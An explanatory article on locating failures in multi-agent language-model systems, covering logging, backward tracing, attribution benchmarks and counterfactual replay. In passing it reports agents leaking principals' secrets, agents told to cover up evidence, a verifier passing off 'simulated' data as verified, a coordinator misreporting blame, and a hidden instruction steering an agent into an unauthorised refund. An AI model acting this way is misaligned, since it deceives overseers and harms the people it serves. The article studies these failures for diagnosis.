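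The Salesforce-led study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, in which each agent acted for a different principal (a person or organisation), recorded the information needed to compare outcomes with what happened between agents. Its 488 scenarios ranged from cooperation on legal documents to negotiations between buyers and sellers. The researchers assessed the runs on three layers:

- The environment layer (L0) records what each agent did, including its tool calls, the results and the files it wrote.
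- The outcome layer (L1) measures whether the final document, database entry or contract is correct.
- The conduct layer (L2) covers how each agent behaved in its messages, including whether it disclosed secrets or made unsupported claims.

In one scenario, a vendor and a client settled a dispute over poor service. Both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed its principal's confidential findings about the cause of an incident, and the judge of conduct gave it 4 out of 10 for disclosure. In a lease negotiation that also passed every outcome check, the seller's agent revealed the lowest price its principal would accept, and the disclosure score was 9. A check of the final contract could not have found either leak, because the information was only in the messages.

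Outcome scores also concealed failures to cooperate. Replacing the lead agent, which wrote the final document, changed the score significantly, but replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. The scoring favoured longer documents. In one legal scenario, the lead agent scored 0.91 although it never contacted the only other agent, which had the excerpts from a town's planning rules that the lead agent wrongly reported as missing.

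The final outputs also did not show where a constraint had been lost. In one case, a legal specialist told the agent coordinating a discount request that the discount was approved on conditions, including a 7% limit on price increases at renewal. The coordinator never passed these conditions on to the agent in charge of the customer database, so they were missing from the final entry. The entry alone does not show whether the legal specialist failed to set conditions, the coordinator dropped them, or the database agent ignored them. The messages show that the coordinator had the conditions and did not send them, which is an interface error.

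An agent may misidentify where an error began. In another run, a coordinator left a customer's case pending and explained that four other agents "did not issue records". But the coordinator had never sent a message to one of them, the marketing agent. An evaluator who trusted the explanation would start by investigating that agent.

The study is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen. The researchers relied on automated tagging, with people checking the most consequential findings. They also ran each company's models mainly in harnesses designed for those models. For these reasons, they make no claims about how failure rates compare across models and harnesses.

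Missing logs are most serious when agents may have a reason to lie, as in the study, where some agents had private instructions to cover up evidence. A statement that a document was "not provided" could be true. It could also be false because the agent never asked for the document (a reasoning error if it knew whom to ask), because a reply was lost on the way (an interface error), or because the agent had the document and concealed it (deception). The final report can be worded identically in all four cases. An environment log can distinguish them because it records which files the agent had, which ones it opened, and which messages it sent and received.

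The same applies to claims about an agent's abilities. In one scenario, a team needed the result of a recent football match, and only one agent could reach the web. It told the others that its attempts had been blocked, and the team failed. The log shows that its built-in web tool had refused two requests and that it never tried the command line, which another agent in the same role used successfully. This suggests an honest mistake. If the agent had retrieved the result and then sent the same message, the log would have been evidence of deception.

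## Locating the error in a recorded run

An investigator with a full record of a run can locate an error by comparing successive copies of the same information, from the agent that first held it to the agent that acted on it. The harness has to save these copies during the run, because a model may write different messages if the run is repeated.

### What to record at each handoff

Many logs contain only what each agent wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers also need to know what each agent read. They examined the 184 failed runs in Who&When, a public collection used for most of the results below. They concluded that in at least 21% of these runs, the agents' outputs alone were not enough to reliably identify the agent, step or message that caused the failure (failure attribution).

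TraceElephant is a collection of runs recorded by a small program that sat between the agents and the model and copied every request and response. The record of each step names the acting agent and contains its complete input, its output and any tool calls with their results. The record of each run also includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code. A diagnostic agent that could search all of this found the responsible component in 66% of 220 failed runs and the decisive step in 30%. Without the inputs, it found the component in 56% and the step in 19%. When it also lacked the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

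To tell an interface error from a reasoning error, an investigator needs at least the sending agent's output and the receiving agent's input. If the two differ, the investigator also needs copies of the message from points in between to find the stage that changed it. The table shows these copies for the handoff from the sourcing agent to the ordering agent in the transport example. As before, the message form in version A has no field for the tax basis.

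| What the harness records | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Content the sender held | Limit 900 euros including 20% tax, offer 850 euros before tax | Same as in A |
| Message as the model wrote it | Both figures with their tax basis | Same as in A |
| Message as sent, after encoding | Limit 900, offer 850 | Both figures with their tax basis |
| Message as received, before parsing | Identical to the message sent | Identical to the message sent |
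| Parser and truncation events | None | None |
| Exact context shown to the model | Limit 900, offer 850 | Both figures with their tax basis |
| Reply and tool call | "Within the limit", books the offer | "Within the limit", books the offer |

Comparing the message as written with the message as sent reveals the error in version A. In version B, each copy of the message matches the one before it, including the copy in the context, and the first mismatch is between the context and the reply.

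The parser should log every field it skips or converts, with the original text, and the harness should log how much it cut from a context and where. Each message also needs to record its run, sender and intended recipient, and to carry an identifier that stays the same from sender to receiver. Otherwise an investigator can't tell a repeated message from a new one, or a late message from a missing one.

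The harness should also record version numbers for the models, prompts, message forms and parsers. If the team adds a tax field to the sender's form while the ordering agent still uses last week's parser, comparing the two version numbers will reveal the mismatch. The harness should save the context as finished text, because a log that stores only a template and its values will produce a different text once someone edits the template.

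Complete records are long. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 275 runs of five multi-agent applications, and the median record had about 108,000 tokens. They also made a compact version with one line per operation, giving its duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview. The strongest model they tested diagnosed faults about as well from the compact version as from the full one, at roughly a ninth of the price. But a short preview could easily omit the words "including tax", so the compact version works better as an index to the full record than as a replacement.

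### Reading backwards from the symptom

The procedure starts at the end of the run.

1. Describe the symptom as a difference from the original request. The order costs 1,020 euros, and the user allowed 900.
2. Find the step that produced the wrong result and the information that step used.
3. Check whether the result follows from that information. If it does, the information itself is wrong or incomplete, so repeat the check on the step that supplied it.
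4. Stop at the first place where a value differs from its source, or does not follow from it, although the source is correct.

In version A, the booking follows from the ordering agent's statement that the offer is within the limit. That statement follows from the agent's context, which contains a limit of 900 euros and an offer of 850. The context matches the message received, which matches the message sent. The message sent differs from the one the sourcing model wrote, so the search stops at the encoding. In version B, the search stops sooner, at the ordering agent's statement, which does not follow from its context.

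A missing condition leaves no wrong value to trace, so the investigator can look for the last copy that contains it. The search can start with the middle copy and halve the range with each check, provided no agent restored the condition after it was lost.

Stopping at the last visible error can miss the cause, because that error may only be where somebody noticed the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes one planning error that caused four visible defects. Repairing the defects one at a time would leave the plan unchanged.

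*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which automates a similar procedure. EMFA derives the conditions for success from the user's request alone and finds the step where the failure became visible. It then works backwards through the steps that supplied information to that point. Next, a model goes through the same steps in chronological order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where one of them corrected it. This prevents EMFA from blaming the failure on a mistake that another agent had already corrected.

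EMFA treats loops separately. An agent that tries the same failed search ten times may never pass on a wrong value that could be traced back, so the method looks for the step that started the repetition. It ends up with at most four candidate steps. A model then reads the log, without rerunning the system, and judges which step, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

### Which step counts as the decisive one

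To score such methods, researchers need to know the right answer for each run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the definition that most later work uses, along with the Who&When collection. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

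Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Human experts decided this by reading the logs.

Other definitions can select a different step in the same run. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a verifier, whose job is to catch invented facts, approves it two steps later. Under the definition above, the invention is decisive because it came first. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier approved the fact. A team might want to repair both agents, but a benchmark allows only one correct answer per run.

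A run may also have no single decisive mistake. The order in the earlier example broke both the tax and the temperature conditions, so it would still fail if only one error were corrected. *DCFA* (2026) covers such cases by choosing the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most.

Even with an agreed definition, experts find the task hard. Three of them spent 84 hours labeling the 184 Who&When runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about roughly 15% to 30% of their own labels, which they settled through discussion. For TraceElephant, Krippendorff's alpha between annotators before discussion was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators may reasonably disagree because they assume different strategies for solving the task, and it collects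 several experts' views of each run. A method that scored 100% on a benchmark with single labels would therefore reproduce one group's decisions even in the doubtful cases.

### How accurate automatic attribution is

Who&When contains 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, averaging about 9 steps each, and 58 much longer runs by Magentic-One, a hand-built system. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the mistake in a run. The model read the whole log at once, judged the steps in order until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it selected as containing the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step where the mistake occurred. On the long runs, no method found the step more than 8.8% of the time.

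These figures are from 2025, and accuracy has risen considerably. The table gives comparable results, rounded to whole percentages.

| Method and model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| ECHO, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 27% | 68% | 27% |
| Scope first, GPT-4o | 68% | 33% | 63% | 28% |
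| Direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, designed ECHO for logs that are too long to read with equal attention throughout. For each step, it keeps the neighbouring steps in full and compresses the others more the further away they are. Three model-based analysts then judge the run independently. Each has different instructions, such as to demand strong evidence or to question assumptions, and their votes count in proportion to their stated confidence. When given the correct answer to the task, ECHO found the exact step of the error in 28% of the long runs and came within five steps in 61%. It used about three times as many tokens as reading the log once.

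The scope-first method comes from *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, by Sun, Li and colleagues. A model first collects a few suspicious steps, at most three in short runs and five in long ones. It can find them by judging every step, or by looking for agents that exceed their authority or repeat a command. The model then reads the whole log again with those steps flagged.

In a control experiment with randomly chosen flags, the method still found the faulty step in 32% of short runs, almost as often as with flags based on the two patterns (33%). Three random flags cover about a third of a nine-step run, so the choice of flags hardly matters there. In the long runs, the two patterns raised accuracy from 15% to 28%.

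*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for current models. In short runs, these models found the step containing the error more often than the elaborate methods had with older models. The researchers write that commercial models only modestly outperform much smaller ones on the long runs, but their table shows 25% to 39% for the commercial models and at most 11% for the small ones.

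The scores for the long runs are imprecise because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs. A score of 39% would then be 11 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. The ranking of the newest models on these runs is therefore unreliable. EMFA improved on the best earlier methods it was compared with by 4.4 percentage points on the short runs and 3.5 on the long ones.

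Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model may contain more information about the faulty step than its answer shows. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the faulty step from a model's internal activations. For seven small open models, the probes found it in 37% to 48% of short runs, while prompting the same models found it in at most 24%. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the same benchmark, and may have partly learned where its errors tend to occur.

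A model that picks the wrong step can also miss by a wide margin. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a small model's predictions for the long runs were often more than 30 steps away from the labelled step. Starting with a model's suggestion can save an investigator time, but the investigator should still compare the copies of the message at the suggested step. Jarmak likewise recommends that humans keep control of assigning causes.

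### Finding several errors in one run

All these methods look for a single step. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, instead try to find every error in a run by learning which kinds of error tend to follow one another. From annotated runs, they calculate how much more often error B occurs in runs that contain error A:

Δ = P(B | A) − P(B | not A)

Suppose fabricated results appear in 60% of runs with a failed search and in 20% of runs without one. If the failed search usually comes first, the method draws an arrow from it to the fabrication based on this difference of 40 percentage points. Hou and colleagues test some of these arrows by repairing the first error, letting the model continue with the original tool results, and checking whether the second error disappears.

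A model then examines a new run in two passes. It first lists the errors it can see, then follows the arrows from these to errors they may have caused and looks for those. On the question-answering runs of *TRAIL*, this raised GPT-oss-120B's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for identifying the kinds of error from 26 to 37 out of 100. The score for naming both the kind and the place of an error only rose from 5 to 9, and in the software repair runs it stayed at zero.

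These scores are not comparable with those for Who&When, because the task is different. Hou and colleagues also built the arrows from all the annotated runs in each collection, including the runs they used to test the method. The improvement may be smaller for a system whose errors follow other patterns.

### Runtime faults that a single trace conceals

Even a complete record may not reveal that something went wrong. The 275 telemetry records mentioned above form a benchmark called AgentChaosBench. Telemetry is the data a running system reports about its operations, such as their duration, status, inputs and outputs. The researchers introduced ten kinds of runtime fault, removed all signs of the intervention from the records and asked models for a ranked list of diagnoses. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested, ranked the right kind of fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs. It found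 the affected component in 31% and got both right in 22%.

The next table shows how often its first three diagnoses included the right fault. Three random guesses would include it in about 7 of 25 runs.

| Injected fault | Runs in which the model listed it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 |
| A call to another agent times out | 23 |
| A tool responds slowly | 11 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
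| Another agent responds slowly | 7 |
| Somebody alters a tool's output | 4 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
| An agent repeats the same call | 2 |
| A guardrail approves a forbidden request | 1 |
| An oversized response fills the context | 0 |

Faults that leave an explicit error message were easy to find. Many others produce a well-formed record, so recognising them requires knowing what should have happened. An altered tool result looks like any other, and an approval that a guardrail should have refused looks legitimate. Repeated calls are an exception because the compact record shows how many there were, but the model still missed most of them. A few lines of code could count them reliably.

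Adding a record of the same task run without a fault helped detect some of these faults. For the model Qwen3-14B, it raised detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. The comparison did not help with bypassed guardrails, and detection of altered outputs got slightly worse. An investigator who suspects either of these last two faults needs an independent reference, such as the policy the guardrail should enforce or the original source of the tool's data.

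### Early origins and ignored evidence

In the Villanova study, Wang and colleagues classified the origins of 95 failed runs and recorded when the errors entered and what happened to them afterwards. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. Someone who reads only the last few messages will therefore usually miss the origin.

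In 37 of the 88 runs, the origin also came before the step that human experts had labelled as decisive, by a median of three steps. It was usually a plan or list of facts containing a wrong assumption, which the agents acted on at the labelled step. The origin and the labelled step coincided in 40 runs. In the remaining 11, the origin came later. In most of these, the experts had chosen a real mistake that the agents later repaired, and a different mistake caused the failure.

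In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on this evidence in seven of those runs and failed to act on it in 60 (88%). In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

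An investigator should therefore trace the wrong value and also look for evidence that contradicted it. If an agent had such evidence in its context and did not use it, that is a reasoning error, even if the original mistake came from a damaged message. The 88% comes from a sample of failed runs, so it does not show how often agents ignore evidence in general. When an agent notices a contradiction and corrects the error, the run may succeed and so be left out of the sample.

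An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 of these runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. No response removed the error completely, though four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the agents soon returned to the same loop in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have followed it again. They used a language model to make these judgements, as in the rest of the study, and did not test them by rerunning the agents.

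### When a benchmark has to blame an agent

For one finding, Wang and colleagues used a text search instead of a model's judgement. They searched all 184 Who&When runs for a particular crash and found it in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%). In each case, the model provider's content filter ended the run by rejecting a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of the 26 cases, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written.

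The benchmark still names a responsible agent for each of these 25 runs, the orchestrator in 4 and another agent in 21, usually the web-browsing agent. Some of these labels may be defensible, because an agent could have made a serious mistake before the crash. But the harness produced the answer that the benchmark scored, and the log can't show whether the agents would have recovered if the run had continued.

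This distorts the scores of attribution methods. A method that attributed the error to the harness in all 25 runs could score at most 33 out of 58 (57%) on the hand-crafted part. A method that always attributed the error to the web-browsing agent would be right in most of the 21 runs without reading them.

Interface errors raise the same difficulty even without a crash. In version A, the message form lost the tax condition and neither agent made a mistake, but an answer in Who&When must name an agent and one of its steps. Whichever agent the experts chose, a method trained on their label would learn to attribute a defect in the form to an agent.

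Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks mark runs that the harness ended, and that evaluations report these runs separately from agents' errors. A benchmark for both interface and reasoning errors would also have to accept a message or a harness component as the cause, and accept "undetermined" when the log lacks the necessary copies. TraceElephant partly meets these requirements because its labels can name a functional part of a system, such as its planning or tool-use module, instead of a separate agent.

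## Testing the cause by replaying the run with a corrected message

Comparing the copies of a message can show that the words "including tax" never reached the ordering agent, but not that their loss caused the wrong order, because the agent might have ignored them anyway. An investigator can test whether the loss was the cause by restoring the run to the moment before the agent acts, putting the words back and letting the run continue. If the order still goes wrong as often as before, the missing words do not explain the failure on their own.

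### How to run the test

1. Restore the state just before the receiving agent acts. This includes its context and everything its tools can read or change, such as the list of existing orders.
2. Replace only the suspect message. The corrected version contains what the sender held and should have passed on. In version A of the transport example, it gives the limit as 900 euros including 20% tax.
3. Let the same model continue with the same settings, and repeat this from the same state, for example 20 times.
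4. Replay the original message from the same state equally often.
5. Compare the two success rates.

Replays with the original message are necessary because a model samples its output, so a failed run may succeed on a second try without any correction. Suppose the ordering agent handles the incomplete message correctly in 15% of runs. An investigator who corrects the message and replays the run once has a 15% chance of seeing a success even if the correction does nothing. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. Replaying the original message also controls for any effect of restarting the run.

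Version B has no defective message to correct, so the investigator would keep the message and change something about the receiver, such as its model, instructions or reply format.

The continuation can be as short as one decision. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) hold a run fixed up to a certain decision, edit only the text the model sees at that point, and sample several decisions from each version. They do this when the traces do not show whether the fault lies in context management or in the model's reasoning. In the transport example, sampling 20 decisions from each version would take 40 model calls without making any bookings. A longer continuation is useful if a later step could still correct or spoil the decision.

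### A two-by-two example

In a hypothetical example, an investigator replays version A 20 times with each combination of two messages and two receivers. A run succeeds if the ordering agent declines the offer of 850 euros before tax or asks whether the limit includes tax.

| | Original message | Corrected message |
|---|---|---|
| Original receiver | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Stronger receiver | 12 of 20 (60%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |

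Each comparison changes either the message or the receiver. The intervals show how uncertain the differences are with only 20 runs per combination.

| Change | Difference in success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the message for the original receiver | +65 points | 35 to 80 |
| Use the stronger receiver with the original message | +45 points | 15 to 66 |
| Correct the message for the stronger receiver | +35 points | 9 to 57 |
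| Use the stronger receiver with the corrected message | +15 points | −7 to 37 |

Correcting the message clearly helps the original receiver, so the missing words contributed to the failure. The receiver still fails in 4 of 20 runs with the corrected message. Those failures are reasoning errors, which a complete message will not prevent.

Upgrading the receiver also clearly helps when the message is incomplete. Correcting the message gave 16 successes with the original receiver, and upgrading the receiver gave 12 with the original message, but the interval for that 20-point difference runs from −8 to 44. We therefore can't conclude from the first two rows that the message matters more.

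The correction raises the success rate by 65 percentage points for the original receiver and 35 for the stronger one. The difference of −30 points is the interaction, which is how much the effect of one change depends on the other. Its interval is about −63 to 3, which includes zero, so 20 runs per combination are too few to establish an interaction. Part of any interaction would also come from the 100% limit on success rates, since the stronger receiver already succeeds in 60% of runs without the correction and can gain at most 40 points.

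Looking for "the cause" is misleading when two causes interact like this. The order went wrong because the message lacked the tax basis and the receiver booked without questioning the limit. Changing either one often prevents the failure, so investigators who varied only the message or only the receiver would attribute the failure to whichever they varied, the interface or the model.

The stronger receiver's 12 successes do not make the message adequate. The message did not tell that receiver whether the limit included tax either, so it must have asked or guessed. Replaying the run for a user whose limit excludes tax would show which it did.

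### Dividing the effect among several causes

Software can apply similar tests to every step of a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that keeps the actions before a chosen step, then repeatedly has the same model choose again from the same context and continues the run from there. Only the random sampling of the model's output changes. If the new runs often succeed where the original failed, success was still possible at that step.

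Redrawing step 1 also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant first step can appear to matter. Shah selects the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. In one of Shah's examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to grant a refund. The agent decides to obey and calls the refund tool one step later. Shah's rule selects the decision, because the outcome is already settled by the time of the call.

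Redrawing alone would not find the error in version A. The sourcing model already writes the full condition, but the message form cuts off the tax basis every time, so the tax basis would still be missing after new draws at either agent. Shah's tool also lets an investigator edit the context at a step or switch to another model from that step onwards. The constructed example uses these two changes.

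To divide an effect between interacting causes, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what each change adds over all the orders in which one could make the changes. In the constructed example, correcting the message adds 65 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second:

φ(message) = (65 + 35) / 2 = 50 points

φ(receiver) = (45 + 15) / 2 = 30 points

Together they account for the 80-point rise from 15% to 95%. The split between them depends on which stronger receiver the investigator chose.

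Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to these steps and almost nothing to the third. The three values add up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. Adding up the effects of single steps gave too large a total, because correcting either step alone prevents the bad outcome, so each looked fully responsible. The tests cover only artificial models with known answers, so they do not show how well the method works on real agents.

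Shapley values also don't show whether fixing a failure requires repairing both of two messages or only one. If an order breaks both the tax limit and the temperature limit because two messages each lost a condition, both messages need repair. If either of two messages could have supplied the missing tax basis, repairing one is enough. In a system without randomness, each message would get a Shapley value of one half in both cases.

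Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, distinguish failures that require repairing two messages from failures that repairing either message would fix. They search for a minimal repair family, which is the collection of all smallest sets of messages whose replacement restores success. The family contains one pair in the first case and two single-message sets in the second.

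The method first confirms that the unchanged run still fails on replay and discards messages that could not have affected the result. It then replaces each remaining message on its own with a clean version. Finally, it tests pairs of messages from different agents if neither message depends on the other and both feed into a later step. It skips any pair containing a message whose replacement alone prevented the failure.

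In 90 simulated cases, the method always found the complete family. It needed an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for testing each message individually and every pair. A pilot with a small language model covered 24 arithmetic tasks in which two solvers reported to a fourth agent that combined their results. The method again found every family, while replacing one message at a time missed all the cases that required two repairs.

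These results depend on favourable conditions. Li and colleagues had damaged the messages on purpose, so they had clean versions to put back, whereas someone investigating a real failure has to write the corrected messages. The method also needs a record of which message fed into which step. When the researchers hid 10% of these links, the share of complete families fell from 100% to 55%. The search does not cover sets of three or more messages, or pairs in which one message influenced the other.

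### How often a proposed correction works

Someone has to propose the correction, and it may be wrong. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested how well current models do this. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock. They had small models do the tasks and kept 62 failures that recurred reliably. Thirteen models then read each failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. Two of the thirteen had also produced some of the failures.

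For each proposal, the software rebuilt the state before the chosen step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matched the recording exactly. The original agent then continued five times after the new action and five times after its original action. Canale and Soulis call the second set a paired placebo and score each proposal by the difference between the two success rates.

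The scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no model succeeded on five of the failures. When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, the researchers could have credited these recoveries to a useless diagnosis.

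One run shows why the placebo has to start from the same step as the correction. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, while the placebo, which repeated the original refund, succeeded in three of five, so the proposed correction had made things worse. Comparing its continuations with the failed recording would have shown only that the run still failed.

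A correction can make a run succeed without showing where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy could fix the run, but so could correcting the refund. To prevent the error in future runs, an investigator still needs to know that the agent never read the policy.

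An earlier study, *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), applied the idea to multi-agent systems. In most of its tests, a Magentic-One orchestrator directed other agents through web research. Such runs often contain several attempts, each with a new plan. For each attempt, a model named an agent and step as the suspected cause of the failure, then rewrote either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent. The system then ran three times with the edit, each time from a saved checkpoint.

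The edits led to success in 17.6% of runs on two sets of harder tasks and 27.5% on an easier set. With a different framework and school-level mathematics problems, the figure was 49%. Ma and colleagues also used the replays to judge the diagnoses:

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
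| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

A diagnosis counted as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. It counted as refuted if the agents mostly followed the edit but made little or no progress. One refuted diagnosis was that the web agent had failed to find a data file. The edit told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, and the run still failed.

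Most results on the harder tasks were inconclusive, usually because the agents did not follow the corrected message. In one case, the orchestrator told the web agent to jump to the end of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, correcting the orchestrator's messages solved three cases that had been inconclusive. So a correction can fail even when the diagnosis is right, because the agent receiving it cannot act on it.

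Ma and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original failure, not with replays of the unedited message, so some of the runs that validated a diagnosis might have succeeded without the edit. If replays of an unedited message succeeded 27.7% of the time, as at the random steps in *ReplayRCA*, at least two of three runs would succeed by chance 19% of the time. Canale and Soulis also cite a study of another system in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures. At that rate, about 1% of diagnoses would be validated by chance. Investigators can't assume a rate because it varies too much between systems.

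### Whether the receiver uses the content

A message might change the receiver's answer merely by lengthening the context or repeating a topic, even if the receiver uses none of its facts. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) separate these effects from the effect of the message's content. They study latent messages, in which one model passes its internal numerical states to another instead of text. They replace the message at the point where it enters the receiver and keep everything else fixed. The receiver gets the sender's message about the same problem, the sender's message about a different problem, a message it generated itself with the same amount of computation, or no message.

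The total effect of a message is then the sum of two parts:

proper − none = (other problem − none) + (proper − other problem)

The first part is the effect of any message of this type, and the second is the effect of the content on the problem at hand. For a model with four billion parameters on school-level mathematics, having a message at all contributed −6.17 percentage points and its content contributed +5.17. These effects nearly cancelled, so the total of −1.00 point understates how much the messages mattered. On harder mathematics problems, the same model gained 15 points, of which 8.33 remained when the message was about a different problem.

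On the school-level problems, the receiver did not clearly do better with the proper message than with one it generated itself. The content was useful, but a second agent may not have been needed to produce it. The tests used two related models, and each setting had between 40 and 100 problems, so many of the uncertainty intervals are wide.

An investigator can use the same control for text. If the corrected message is longer than the original, they could add a third version of similar length that replaces the tax condition with an irrelevant fact, such as the carrier's opening hours. If both longer messages produce the same improvement, it does not come from the tax condition.

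A correction that makes no difference is also ambiguous, because the receiver may already have had the information or may be unable to use it in this form. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) distinguishes these cases with tasks that the receiver can solve only by using facts that only the sender has. If the receiver succeeds on those tasks, the channel works, and a null result elsewhere suggests that the receiver did not need the message. Across five models, the message's content had a large effect when the receiver needed the sender's private facts and a small or undetectable effect when it did not.

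### What can invalidate a replay

A replay is informative only if the restored run resembles the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who attributes a failure to part of an agent's history should change that part and run the continuation. They also ask researchers to report a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. They say neither *DoVer* nor *Causal Agent Replay* reports one.

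Their own experiment shows that comparing restored copies with one another can miss hidden state. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a model. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshot had left out the current position in the random number sequence that decided which calls failed, and saving that position removed every difference.

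Comparing the final results would not have revealed the problem, because the program retried failed calls until they succeeded. The experiment included no model, so it does not show how often such differences change an agent's behaviour. Hidden random state can also make 20 replays less informative than they look, because the runs are not independent if every replay draws the same tool failures.

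In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and executed the recorded code again without a model. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from text about when login tokens expire. When they ignored printed output, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to 4. When they compared only test results, 70 runs matched with either method.

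The weaker checks may not be sufficient, because two reconstructions that pass every check can still behave differently afterwards. In one case, Liu and Lu logged out with the current login token in each reconstruction and then tried to add a playlist with an earlier token. One reconstruction accepted the request and the other rejected it. The reconstructions differed in which tokens happened to be identical, which none of the checks covered. Liu and Lu used one old version of AppWorld and did not measure whether such differences change conclusions about repairs.

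A model that runs on a provider's servers may reply differently to identical requests. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model identical requests with the same random seed, none of four comparable pairs of replies matched, while all 34 calls matched on a system they controlled. The sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed. An investigator who uses a hosted model should compare success rates for the original and corrected messages over many runs instead of expecting one run to repeat exactly. This works if every run starts from the same restored state and the investigator alternates between the two messages, so that an update to the model affects both equally.

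Replaying a run with tools that have external effects can cause harm and make the test invalid. Replaying the ordering agent 40 times with a live booking tool could order 40 lorries, and the later runs would start with the earlier orders already in place. Shah therefore excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. Recorded results can replace a live tool only while the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. If a corrected message leads it to request another offer, the recording may have no result for that request.

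The restored state also has to be consistent with the corrected message. If the ordering agent has already booked the transport, correcting its context leaves it with a tax limit and a booking that violates that limit, which might never have happened with the correct message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish between changing only what the agent sees and changing the event together with its consequences. To test whether a complete message would have prevented the booking, the investigator has to restore the state from before it was made.

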